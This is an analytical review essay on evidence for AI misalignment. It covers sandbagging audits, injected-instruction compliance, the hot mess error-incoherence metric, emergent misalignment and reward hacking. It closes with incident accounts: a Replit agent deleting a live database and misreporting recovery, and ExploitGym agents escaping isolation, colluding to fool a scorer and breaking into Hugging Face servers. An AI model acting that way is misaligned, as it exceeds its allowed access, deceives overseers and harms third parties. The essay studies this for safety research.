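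Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs but showed all four elements in only 30%. Even if it misbehaved in every run that had all four, at least 45% of the runs in which it misbehaved lacked one or more. Skeptics can cite this as evidence that much of what looks like scheming comes from agents that only partly understand the situation. But an agent that noticed everything and gave no reason would also fall short of four, which weakens this evidence. The judge also sometimes labeled neutral phrases as malicious, although it agreed substantially with a human expert.

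AM-Bench doesn't show whether explicit prohibitions would have stopped the misconduct, since Zhang and colleagues left the effect of protective instructions for later work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's near-perfect record also doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them alike. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The four benchmarks covered different risks, so a model may resist one kind of pressure better than another.

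### When a model can tell that the act is wrong

An agent might break a clear rule without recognizing that the rule applies to what it is doing, so researchers have looked for cases where the model can identify its own act as unwanted. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found o3 cheating on programming tasks by exploiting how they were scored. When METR asked it afterwards whether it had done what the user intended, it answered no.

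The knowing violations that Li and colleagues describe come from ODCV-Bench (short for outcome-driven constraint violations), which pressures agents to improve a performance figure while respecting ethical, legal or safety constraints. The finding that the violations were knowing is based on a separate evaluation, in which the models behind the agents judged the agents' actions to be unethical.

Both results show that the models could apply the relevant standard. This rules out the explanation that the models had no idea what users want, much as MASK ruled out ignorance as the explanation for some false statements. But the models gave these verdicts when asked, so a skeptic can still argue that they had the knowledge but didn't use it while they worked.

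In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do when they have evidence of a problem while working. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled several necessary pieces of information in each. One database question, for example, asks about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could not reliably succeed by guessing, but they could call a tool that acted as a knowledgeable colleague and supplied the missing detail if their question was specific enough.

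When given all the information they needed, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to notice missing information and ask for it, success rates ranged from 5.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could write the queries but were poor at recognizing when they needed help.

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 records of failure. One category covers agents that had explicit evidence that their result was wrong and submitted it anyway. On programming tasks, some agents saw their tests fail, were prompted to reconsider, and resubmitted without fixing the problem. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result.

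This category made up 45% of Claude's "alignment" failures on the database tasks when it had no colleague to ask, but that was only nine of 20 records. Across all four models in that condition, it accounted for 21 of 82 alignment failures. The same models had 391 logic failures, and 76% to 88% of those in the two GPT models came from applying a wrong belief.

Submitting an empty answer after stating that the task is impossible is also poor evidence of a wrong aim. The agent had nobody to ask, and it hid nothing from anyone reading its reasoning. When the colleague was available to ask, 8 of Claude's 20 alignment failures were still of this kind, which is harder to excuse. But an agent trying to pass off bad work would have had more reason to submit a plausible answer than an empty one. GPT-5.4 came closer to doing that when it based a query on a database column that did not exist, according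 to the documentation it had. Trinh and colleagues call this fabrication and distinguish it from misunderstanding, though a skeptic could say the model confabulated the column despite the evidence against it.

### Agents that follow too many instructions

Instead of ignoring a clear instruction, some agents obey text that nobody asked them to obey. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers took 89 tasks, moved necessary information from the user's request to a place the agent would naturally look, and put a harmless, unrelated instruction next to it. In one task, the user wants to recover missing records from a damaged database. A nearby note describes what is wrong with the database and includes an instruction to save the operating system's version number to a file.

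Mavali and colleagues calculated two rates for each agent. U is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task after seeing the useful information, counting only tasks it could solve when the request was complete. R is the share of runs in which it left the unrelated instruction alone after seeing it. They multiplied the two to get a score for task alignment:

T = U × R

| Agent | U | R | T |
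| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the ten agents at using the information it needed, but it also carried out most of the unrelated instructions. In the database task, its reasoning listed saving the version number as something the task "also requires". Claude Opus 4.7 declined to save it because the instruction had not come from the user. The most common fault across models was doing the job properly and then doing extra work.

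This is good evidence for a skeptical reading of some agent misconduct. An agent with a private aim would have no use for a file containing a version number. GPT-5.5 seems to have lost track of whose instructions counted, a failure of judgment that skill at the task does not fix. The agents weren't obeying blindly, since MiniMax-M2.7 disregarded 88% of instructions unrelated to its work, but only 50% of those the researchers tailored to the task. A human contractor might also follow a harmless note that appeared to belong to the project, so the scoring may be too harsh on some agents.

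Over-compliance doesn't make an agent safe, however. An agent that adopts a harmful aim from something it reads may pursue it with all its skill, and will do as much damage as if the aim were its own. Mavali and colleagues chose harmless instructions, so their results don't show how often agents would accept dangerous ones. They also tested six defenses that filter or mark the text an agent reads. One reduced GPT-5.4 mini's rate of following unrelated instructions from 65% to 3%, but it also removed useful information, so the share of tasks the model completed fell from 36% to 1%.

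Over-compliance is also a poor explanation for the cases in *Instrumental Choices*. Policy documents forbade the shortcut and the prompt did not ask for it, so an agent that followed every instruction it saw would have avoided it. But agents took the shortcut more often when it became necessary.

### Telling inability from lack of effort

A low score may mean that a model can't do a task or that it isn't using an ability it has, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro and its blocks. A model could also have learned to underperform in particular circumstances, which researchers call sandbagging. These distinctions matter to skeptics because they usually explain failure as incapacity, and to their critics because a test of dangerous abilities is useless if the model underperforms on it.

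Brief further training can help tell these cases apart. Suppose two models each answer 30% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. Researchers train both on a handful of correct worked answers and test them on new questions. A handful of examples can't teach much chemistry, so if one model jumps to 80%, it probably had most of the ability already. If the other stays near 30%, inability is the better explanation. The examples need to show good answers because reinforcement learning alone can only strengthen answers the model produces, so it can't help a model that never produces a good one.

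In a 2025 study called *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team of researchers at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify them. Methods that only looked at the models' answers failed because a model can convincingly imitate a weaker one. Training was a much better way to recover the ability, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the underperforming models to full performance.

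The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that had not been holding back, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging. An honest model may have misunderstood the expected format and learned it from the example. A skeptic can add that the researchers made the models underperform, so the study doesn't measure how often models learn to do so on their own. Even a large improvement shows only that the model had an ability it wasn't using, possibly because of a habit of giving short answers.

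Trinh and colleagues' attempt to train better judgment raises the same problem. They trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks, rewarding each question that uncovered missing information and slightly penalizing each irrelevant one. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks it hadn't trained on. Training on database work also improved its questions on programming work, and vice versa, so what it learned wasn't limited to one kind of task.

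They conclude that these models are undertrained in judgment, not incapable of it. That is plausible, but the training may have either taught the model to notice gaps or only encouraged it to mention gaps it could already detect. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the model's earlier failures were failures of capability if it had to learn a new skill, but they fit the unintended goal of finishing without help if it already had the ability. Testing the model after 5, 20 and 60 practice tasks would help distinguish these explanations, because an existing ability should appear early and a new skill should develop more gradually.

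## Do more capable systems fail at random or in a consistent direction?

Qwen3 32B is a small model by current standards, and larger models may fail in different ways. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that the smarter something is, the less its behavior looks like the pursuit of any one goal. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume the opposite, that a smarter system will pursue its aims more single-mindedly. If Sohl-Dickstein is right, the failures of very capable AI systems should look more like disorganization than like the determined pursuit of a harmful goal.

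He tested the theory with a small survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Four people listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held among living creatures, among AI models and among organizations.

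This result reflects the opinions of a few people, who agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. The question about coherence also combined how well a single fixed aim explains an entity's behavior, how consistent its goals are, and how far it undermines itself. A low rank for coherence doesn't mean that an entity is weak. A large company may pursue hundreds of aims and waste effort on all of them, yet it affects the world far more than a snail with two or three.

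Sohl-Dickstein and four other researchers, including another Anthropic employee, then used measurements instead of opinions. They measured how much of a model's error comes from consistently favouring one wrong outcome, and how much comes from giving different answers on different attempts.

### Steady errors and scattered errors

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has a bias. A scale whose reading jumps about each time someone steps on it has variance. Hägele and colleagues apply the same distinction to a model that answers one question many times:

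error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same error every time, and it approaches 1 when nearly all the error comes from variance.

The calculation is easiest to follow with squared distances. If a question has four options, we write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the correct answer. To find the squared bias, we average the model's answers first, then take the squared distance from that average to the correct answer. The variance is the average squared distance between the model's answers and their average.

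Two models that are each wrong 60% of the time can differ in bias. When the first is wrong, it always picks the same option, so its average answer is 0.4 for the correct option and 0.6 for that wrong one. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6² = 0.72. The second spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.4)² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. Every wrong answer is at a squared distance of 2 from the right one, so both models have a total error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The variance is the total error minus the squared bias. The table adds two more models.

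| Model | Correct | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always errs to the same option | 40% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Spreads errors over three options | 40% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Rarely errs, always to the same option | 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The first two models have the same accuracy, but asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer would help with only one of them. The model that scatters its errors gives the correct option 40% of the time and each of the others only 20%, so its most common answer will almost always be right. This method will almost always fail with the other model, because it gives one particular wrong answer more often than the correct one.

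Hägele and colleagues tested this kind of repair with OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. Averaging four answers would reduce the variance of the steady model in the table from 0.48 to 0.12, and its error-incoherence from 0.40 to 0.14. An agent usually can't use this method because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

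The last two rows of the table show that the score can be misleading. A model that guesses at random scores 0.50, although the blog post by Hägele and colleagues equates a score of 1 with random errors. The last model scores 0.90, although all its errors are identical. With squared error, a model that picks the same wrong option whenever it errs has an error-incoherence equal to its accuracy on that question, so it looks more "incoherent" as it improves.

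### Longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. All of these models are now old. Besides GPQA, they used the general-knowledge test MMLU and SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the result. They also asked the models about safety-related attitudes, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. They took at least 30 samples per question or task.

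For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from ten different sets of example questions, with three answers for each set. The variance therefore includes sensitivity to the examples in the prompt as well as chance. This fits the skeptics' account, in which brittleness and randomness are both forms of unreliability.

The researchers sorted the questions by how much the model wrote before answering, divided them into equal groups and calculated error-incoherence for each group. The paper's most robust finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning across the models and kinds of task, and with the number of actions the agent took in SWE-bench.

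Models usually reason longer on harder questions, which could explain why longer reasoning goes with more incoherence. To reduce the effect of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although the two halves had similar accuracy. But telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the extra reasoning lets a model correct more of its own mistakes. Length itself therefore doesn't seem to cause the incoherence. A model may write more when it is undecided, and also be more likely to answer differently next time.

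One of the safety questions, about being disconnected, is relevant to the shutdown experiments. When the researchers asked it repeatedly, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in nearly every sample. A model with a stable goal of staying on should have answered more consistently. However, the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, and a multiple-choice answer about shutdown is weaker evidence than an agent's behavior when a shutdown warning appears.

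The SWE-bench result is weaker evidence about goals than it seems, because a unit test has only two outcomes. If an agent passes a test in a share y of its runs, the squared bias is (1 − y)², the variance is y(1 − y), and the error-incoherence equals the pass rate, y. An agent that makes a random mistake in half its runs and one that deliberately breaks the same function in half its runs would both score 0.5. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine what the failed code did.

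### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of model size using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were also more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were equally consistent or less consistent, a trend the researchers call noisy.

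The pattern on hard questions arose because bias fell with model size at roughly the same rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. Since variance still fell, the larger models weren't becoming more erratic in absolute terms. Results were similar on GPQA and for Google's Gemma 3 models on both tests, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not follow the trend on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

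The researchers also built a toy system to see whether a model learns to aim at the right target before it learns to reach it reliably. They took a mathematical function shaped like a long, narrow bowl in four dimensions:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is the current position, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A determines how steep the bowl is in each direction. A simple program walked downhill from 20,000 random starting points, and the researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict its next step. They let each transformer take 2,048 steps of its own from 4,096 starting points and recorded where it finished. As the transformers got larger, they finished closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that these models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue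 it over a long sequence of steps.

This is the cleanest experiment in the paper, but it uses "variance" differently, to mean the scatter of end points from different starting points. The transformers always chose their most probable output, so a repeated run from the same point would have ended in the same place. Suppose a faulty model always stops halfway to the bottom, and its starting points lie evenly around the bowl. Its average end point would be the bottom, so it would have no bias and a large variance, even though its fault is systematic. The result may still be right about these transformers, but the numbers can't rule out consistent faults of this kind.

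### Did the measurement produce the trend?

The headline results do not use squared distances. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

error = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f)

Here y is the correct answer, f is a single answer from the model, and f̄ is a kind of average of all its answers. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The average is geometric, so it is calculated by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) examines how this affects the average when each answer is a single letter. Each answer is treated as a probability of almost 1 for the chosen option and about one in a trillion for each of the others. Multiplying these probabilities almost eliminates all but the most common option from the average.

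If m is the share of answers that went to the most common option and q the share that went to the correct option, the bias term is roughly proportional to m − q and the variance to 1 − m. When the most common answer is correct, m equals q, so the bias is zero and all the error counts as variance, even if the model makes the same mistake every time it errs. The steady model in the table above would score 0.67 by this method, compared with 0.40 using squared distances. The scattered model would score 1, as would the model that is right 90% of the time and makes the same error the other 10%.

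Suppose a small model answers a hard question correctly 20% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A larger model answers correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives that same wrong answer. Error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 1 by the logarithmic method and from 0.2 to 0.6 by squared distances, even though both models make the same mistake. According to *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, this property of the metric can produce the headline trend with model size by itself.

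Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with squared error. This partly answers the criticism because the effect is weaker with that measure, although the example shows that it doesn't disappear. The criticism also weakens the finding about reasoning length less. Longer and shorter attempts at the same question were nearly equally accurate, so a change in accuracy can't easily explain the difference between them. For those comparisons, the researchers also had the strongest models give a probability for each option, because a single letter would not have shown how uncertain the models were.

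Both methods also assume the answer key is right, so a faulty key, like those in τ-bench, would look like a consistent bias in the model.

### What critics say the results mean

Most of the criticism concerned the word "incoherence", which ordinarily suggests a muddled and ineffective system. On the paper's measure, however, a broken model that answers "A" to everything scores 0, and an excellent model that makes a few random errors may score close to 1. A reader told that capable models are "more incoherent" could easily conclude that they are less able to carry out a plan. Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligent AI. They renamed the measure "error-incoherence" and clarified that it describes the make-up of errors, not how often a model errs or how consistent its successes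 are. Their revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

The researchers still argue that it matters whether errors are random or consistent. If a model misbehaves differently each time, its copies are less likely to push in the same direction, and a single copy is less likely to keep pushing in one direction for a week. This is a reasonable point about cooperation and persistence, but it depends on what the researchers count as the outcome. An agent might take data it was forbidden to touch by guessing a password on one run and copying a backup on the next. Its errors look scattered if the researchers record the method, but identical if they record who ends up with the data. Varied behavior can also serve a goal, as when a good poker player deliberately plays the same hand in different ways.

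Another objection is that a consistent error may come from inability. The smallest transformers in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they couldn't predict the steps well enough, and nobody attributes that bias to a goal of reaching a different point in the bowl. If bias is often a lack of skill, then a fall in bias as models grow may only mean that they are acquiring the skill, and it is little evidence about whether they are losing wrong goals.

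The paper's defenders reply that the method covers scheming, because a deceptive system that consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted would show up as bias. That is true if the test gives the system a chance to bring about that outcome. A scheming model has no reason to answer a multiple-choice chemistry question wrongly, and it has a reason to answer correctly if good marks lead to wider use. We would therefore expect low bias on such tests both from a harmless model and from one that is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

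The finding about longer reasoning has a rival explanation too. Some questions may have only one answer that can be defended in a few lines, but several that look defensible after a page of argument. If so, longer attempts at a question will scatter over more answers whether a person or a model writes them, and the result reflects the questions rather than the models. Hägele and colleagues don't identify a mechanism, so they can't answer this objection directly. The correlation holds either way, and it may be enough for someone who has to rely on a model's answer to a hard question. But forecasting how future systems will behave also requires assuming that whatever causes the scatter will persist.

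Critics also doubt that the hot mess theory fits what developers are building. Companies want agents that can work for days, and an agent that kept changing its aim would never finish. These critics conclude that any system able to carry out a long project must hold a goal steady, whatever its errors on exam questions look like. But the hot mess theory is about the failures that remain even when a system can do this. A surgeon who concentrates throughout a six-hour operation may still make unpredictable slips. Developers put much effort into reducing total error and very little into changing the mix of bias and variance, so a growing ability to finish long tasks doesn't show which kind of failure will be left.

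Hägele and colleagues offer a general reason to expect random failures. A language model traces a path through a huge space of possible states, and only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems optimize for a fixed goal. This argument proves little by itself. Systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction, yet training finds them because it does not search at random. Sohl-Dickstein's side accepts the comparison and says that developers have to work for every useful property, including the steady pursuit of a goal. But then the argument gives no reason to think that systems will acquire the right goal before they can pursue a goal steadily, as the theory requires. Their other reason, that uncorrected errors compound over a long task, is stronger.

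### When the training goal itself is wrong

The paper contains a warning that skeptics should take seriously. Hägele and colleagues split the bias into two parts:

bias = bias from missing the training objective + bias in the training objective

A model's bias has two parts. The first is the average difference between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is the difference between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. The researchers expect a model's variance and the first part of its bias to shrink towards zero as it becomes more capable. The second part need not shrink, because a more capable model only gets better at what the training rewarded. If the training objective is badly chosen, the second part could eventually account for nearly all the error.

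The researchers believe this hardly affected their own tasks, where the target was a correct answer or a passed test. Many real training objectives are less exact, such as scores that reward guessing and ratings that reward flattery. In the blog post, Hägele and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly specified goals. They imagine a future accident in which an AI means to run a nuclear plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down, but they also say that coherent pursuit of badly chosen training goals remains a problem.

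The best-known empirical argument for random failure gives some evidence against models developing strange goals unrelated to their training and pursuing them relentlessly, but not against capable models pursuing a goal their developers rewarded by mistake. This exception is large and covers much of what the skeptics' critics call misalignment.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

Some evidence of consistent misbehavior comes from models that researchers have deliberately trained on bad data. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on nothing but insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it with wrong medical and financial advice and many other kinds of data.

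Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can also make a model worse at everything, which might explain its bad answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this damage from misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen harmful or faulty datasets and tested the 104 resulting models for eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery, discrimination, invented facts and hostility to humans. They removed test questions on the same subject as the training data and discarded answers that made no sense.

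For each behavior they compared its rate before training, r, with its rate afterwards, r′:

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

If a model deceived in 20% of its answers before and 60% afterwards, the shift is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5. Dividing by 1 − r, where r is the earlier rate, adjusts for common behaviors having less room to increase.

The average shift was 0.233, compared with −0.023 for models trained on good answers, almost always to the same prompts. The content of the answers therefore caused the misbehavior, rather than the subject matter or training by itself. Some loss of skill may have contributed, since Ministral-3-14B had both the largest shift (0.565) and the largest drop in ability (6.7 percentage points). Across all the combinations, though, loss of ability was only weakly related to the shifts in behaviors where a wrong answer could be an honest mistake.

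Domingues and colleagues then tested whether the eight behaviors rose and fell together. After subtracting the average effect of each dataset, they found that a single component explained 77.5% of the remaining variation, with all eight behaviors increasing together along it. If the behaviors had varied independently, no component would have explained nearly that much. A second component, mostly deception, explained another 9.8%.

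The 77.5% describes differences between trained models, not repeated answers from one model, so it is weaker evidence for a consistent direction than it first appears. A model that shifted more than others on flattery usually shifted more on discrimination and hostility as well. This may be partly because some models absorb this kind of training more readily than others. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on anything (0.001), possibly because the method altered only part of its unusual network. A few models that change a lot and a few that hardly change would produce a strong common component even if none of them contained anything like a single bad character.

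The profiles are also evidence against a single "evil" setting. Earlier studies usually measured emergent misalignment as a single rate, based on a handful of open questions. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates on eight such questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Training on insecure code and on faulty math left that rate at zero on average, but insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and faulty math raised deception by 0.31. Deception was the largest shift in nine of the thirteen datasets. Its test questions came from MASK's pressure prompts, and the models already answered 40% to 70% of them deceptively before the harmful training.

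*An Investigation of Model Coherence* adds that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when researchers resample their answers. The two findings are compatible. Suppose training raises the share of harmful answers from 2% to 30% on every topic. The model now leans clearly in one direction, but most of its answers are still harmless, and nobody can predict which ones won't be. If answers are scored only as harmful or harmless, the squared-error method attributes 70% of this model's error to variance, an error-incoherence of 0.70. Variance can therefore make up most of a model's error even when its behavior has changed greatly and systematically.

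This result partly supports both sides. A model that learns "give bad answers" from bad medical advice has generalized poorly, as skeptics would expect. But its failure isn't random, because random damage should have affected the comparison models too. The researchers supplied the bad data, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training would teach a model the same thing.

### How cheating changes a measure of capability

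Cheating on tests also bears on whether failures are consistent, since nobody at the laboratory set out to teach it. METR, which caught o3 exploiting its scoring, also estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The model's "time horizon" is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

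In June 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A third scoring method gave 71 hours.

Scoring the cheating as success noticeably raised the estimate, so the cheating was not a rare accident. It must have affected enough runs on long tasks to move the curve, and it must often have worked. Random errors usually lower a score, so errors that repeatedly raise it have a consistent direction, as the warning about badly specified objectives would lead us to expect.

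The factor of 24 exaggerates the amount of cheating, though. METR has said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because few of its current tasks are long enough. A handful of runs can therefore change the estimate a lot. The figures also don't show whether the model could have done those tasks without cheating. The lowest figure is the best guide to the model's skill unless it could have, in which case that figure is too low.

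The result is awkward for the skeptics' account because finding a working shortcut in an unfamiliar test takes skill. An evaluator who counts the cheating as plain failure records the model as less capable. A company therefore has to decide how to interpret the cheating before it can judge how capable the model is and how much to worry about it.

### More risk from the same rate of misbehavior

The danger could grow as models become more capable, even if the hot mess theory is right and they are no more likely to pursue a wrong goal than current ones. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect more risk from more capable systems. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned.

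Only Redwood Research's first reason concerns the chance that a model is badly misaligned. Redwood argues that as models become better at reasoning that people can't read, they become more likely to work against their developers without being caught. It also expects future abilities to come increasingly from long reinforcement learning, which it thinks makes misalignment more likely. The evidence on error-incoherence weakens this reason if the theory holds up.

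The second reason is that people give more capable systems more work, more access and less supervision. Today people often check what an AI has done, especially where a mistake would be serious, but checking everything would waste much of the benefit of a system that works well. If the rate of serious misbehavior falls from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000 while the number of tasks grows a hundredfold, there will be ten times as many incidents, and a person will be watching during a smaller share of them.

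The third is that a capable system can do more damage when it misbehaves. A weak model that tried to break out of a company's control or quietly sabotage its security would probably fail, but a stronger one might succeed. The rate of successful attempts could therefore rise from almost nothing even if models tried no more often.

Redwood Research roughly estimates the combined effect, assuming a company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. It guesses that AIs able to triple the speed of AI research would pose risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The guess rises to about 5% for AIs that speed up the research tenfold, and to 25% for AIs barely able to automate it completely. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain, and they are based on judgment rather than measured rates. Someone who thinks misaligned goals are much rarer would lower all of these estimates,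 but could still expect the risk to rise steeply with capability.

The second reason also applies to accidents. An agent that occasionally deletes the wrong files does far more harm on a hospital's servers than on a student's laptop, whether or not it has a goal. So skeptics who expect only scattered errors still have reason to worry about more capable systems, because customers will trust a system that fails once in 10,000 tasks with things they would never hand to one that fails every day.

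## What did the agent break-ins of 2026 show?

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,000 executives. The software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an app and, by his account, had told it to make no more changes without permission. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after a query came back empty. It also told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he did.

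Skeptics can explain this without assuming a hidden aim. Deleting the database did not help finish the app. The agent failed to follow an instruction, misread an empty result and then made a false statement about recovery. Its talk of panic may only imitate what people write after such mistakes. Replit's remedy suited an unreliable tool: it separated development databases from live ones so that a stray command would do less harm.

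Ignorance may not explain everything even in Lemkin's case. He complained that the agent had earlier filled the app with invented people and covered up bugs with false reports, which training that rewards work for looking finished could produce. But nothing in the case took planning or unusual skill, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face a year later took a good deal of both.

### How a hacking test reached Hugging Face

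In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to find out the most its models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. But they all installed software from the same internal store, which gave them a way around both restrictions.

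OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store itself. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the store. OpenAI blocked the weakness it had found, switched to a fresh copy of the store and resumed testing on 7 July.

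Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research give the fullest account of the following week in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that on 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the weakness it was supposed to use could never give it the flag. It had noticed other agents using the same store, and it left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

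The agents soon found a way to calculate the correct flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. They set out to fool this check, although OpenAI didn't have one. Some tried to swap the programs they were supposed to break into for easier ones, while others worked on falsifying their own records or tampering with the scoring. An agent with a large remaining budget coordinated much of this, and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

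The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records there that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed on the internet. The next morning the same agent got the company's servers to reveal internal data, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. About 700 took part in all. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from their first foothold to administrator-level access in several of the company's computing clusters.

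Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration, among other things, and did not intend to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but without its usual cyber safeguards.

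### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' step-by-step reasoning. They estimate that the agents in these transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity that week. They could not run the internal model to see how it would behave in other circumstances. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI offers its own explanation, which the investigators did not check.

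OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting, though they still stand by their conclusions.

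A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading, because the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens and were too long for the three investigators to read themselves. The model made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They can't rule out that it deliberately misled them.

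This matters most for claims about motive. The table shows what the AI reader found in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the AI reader's labels carefully.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
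| A solution, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

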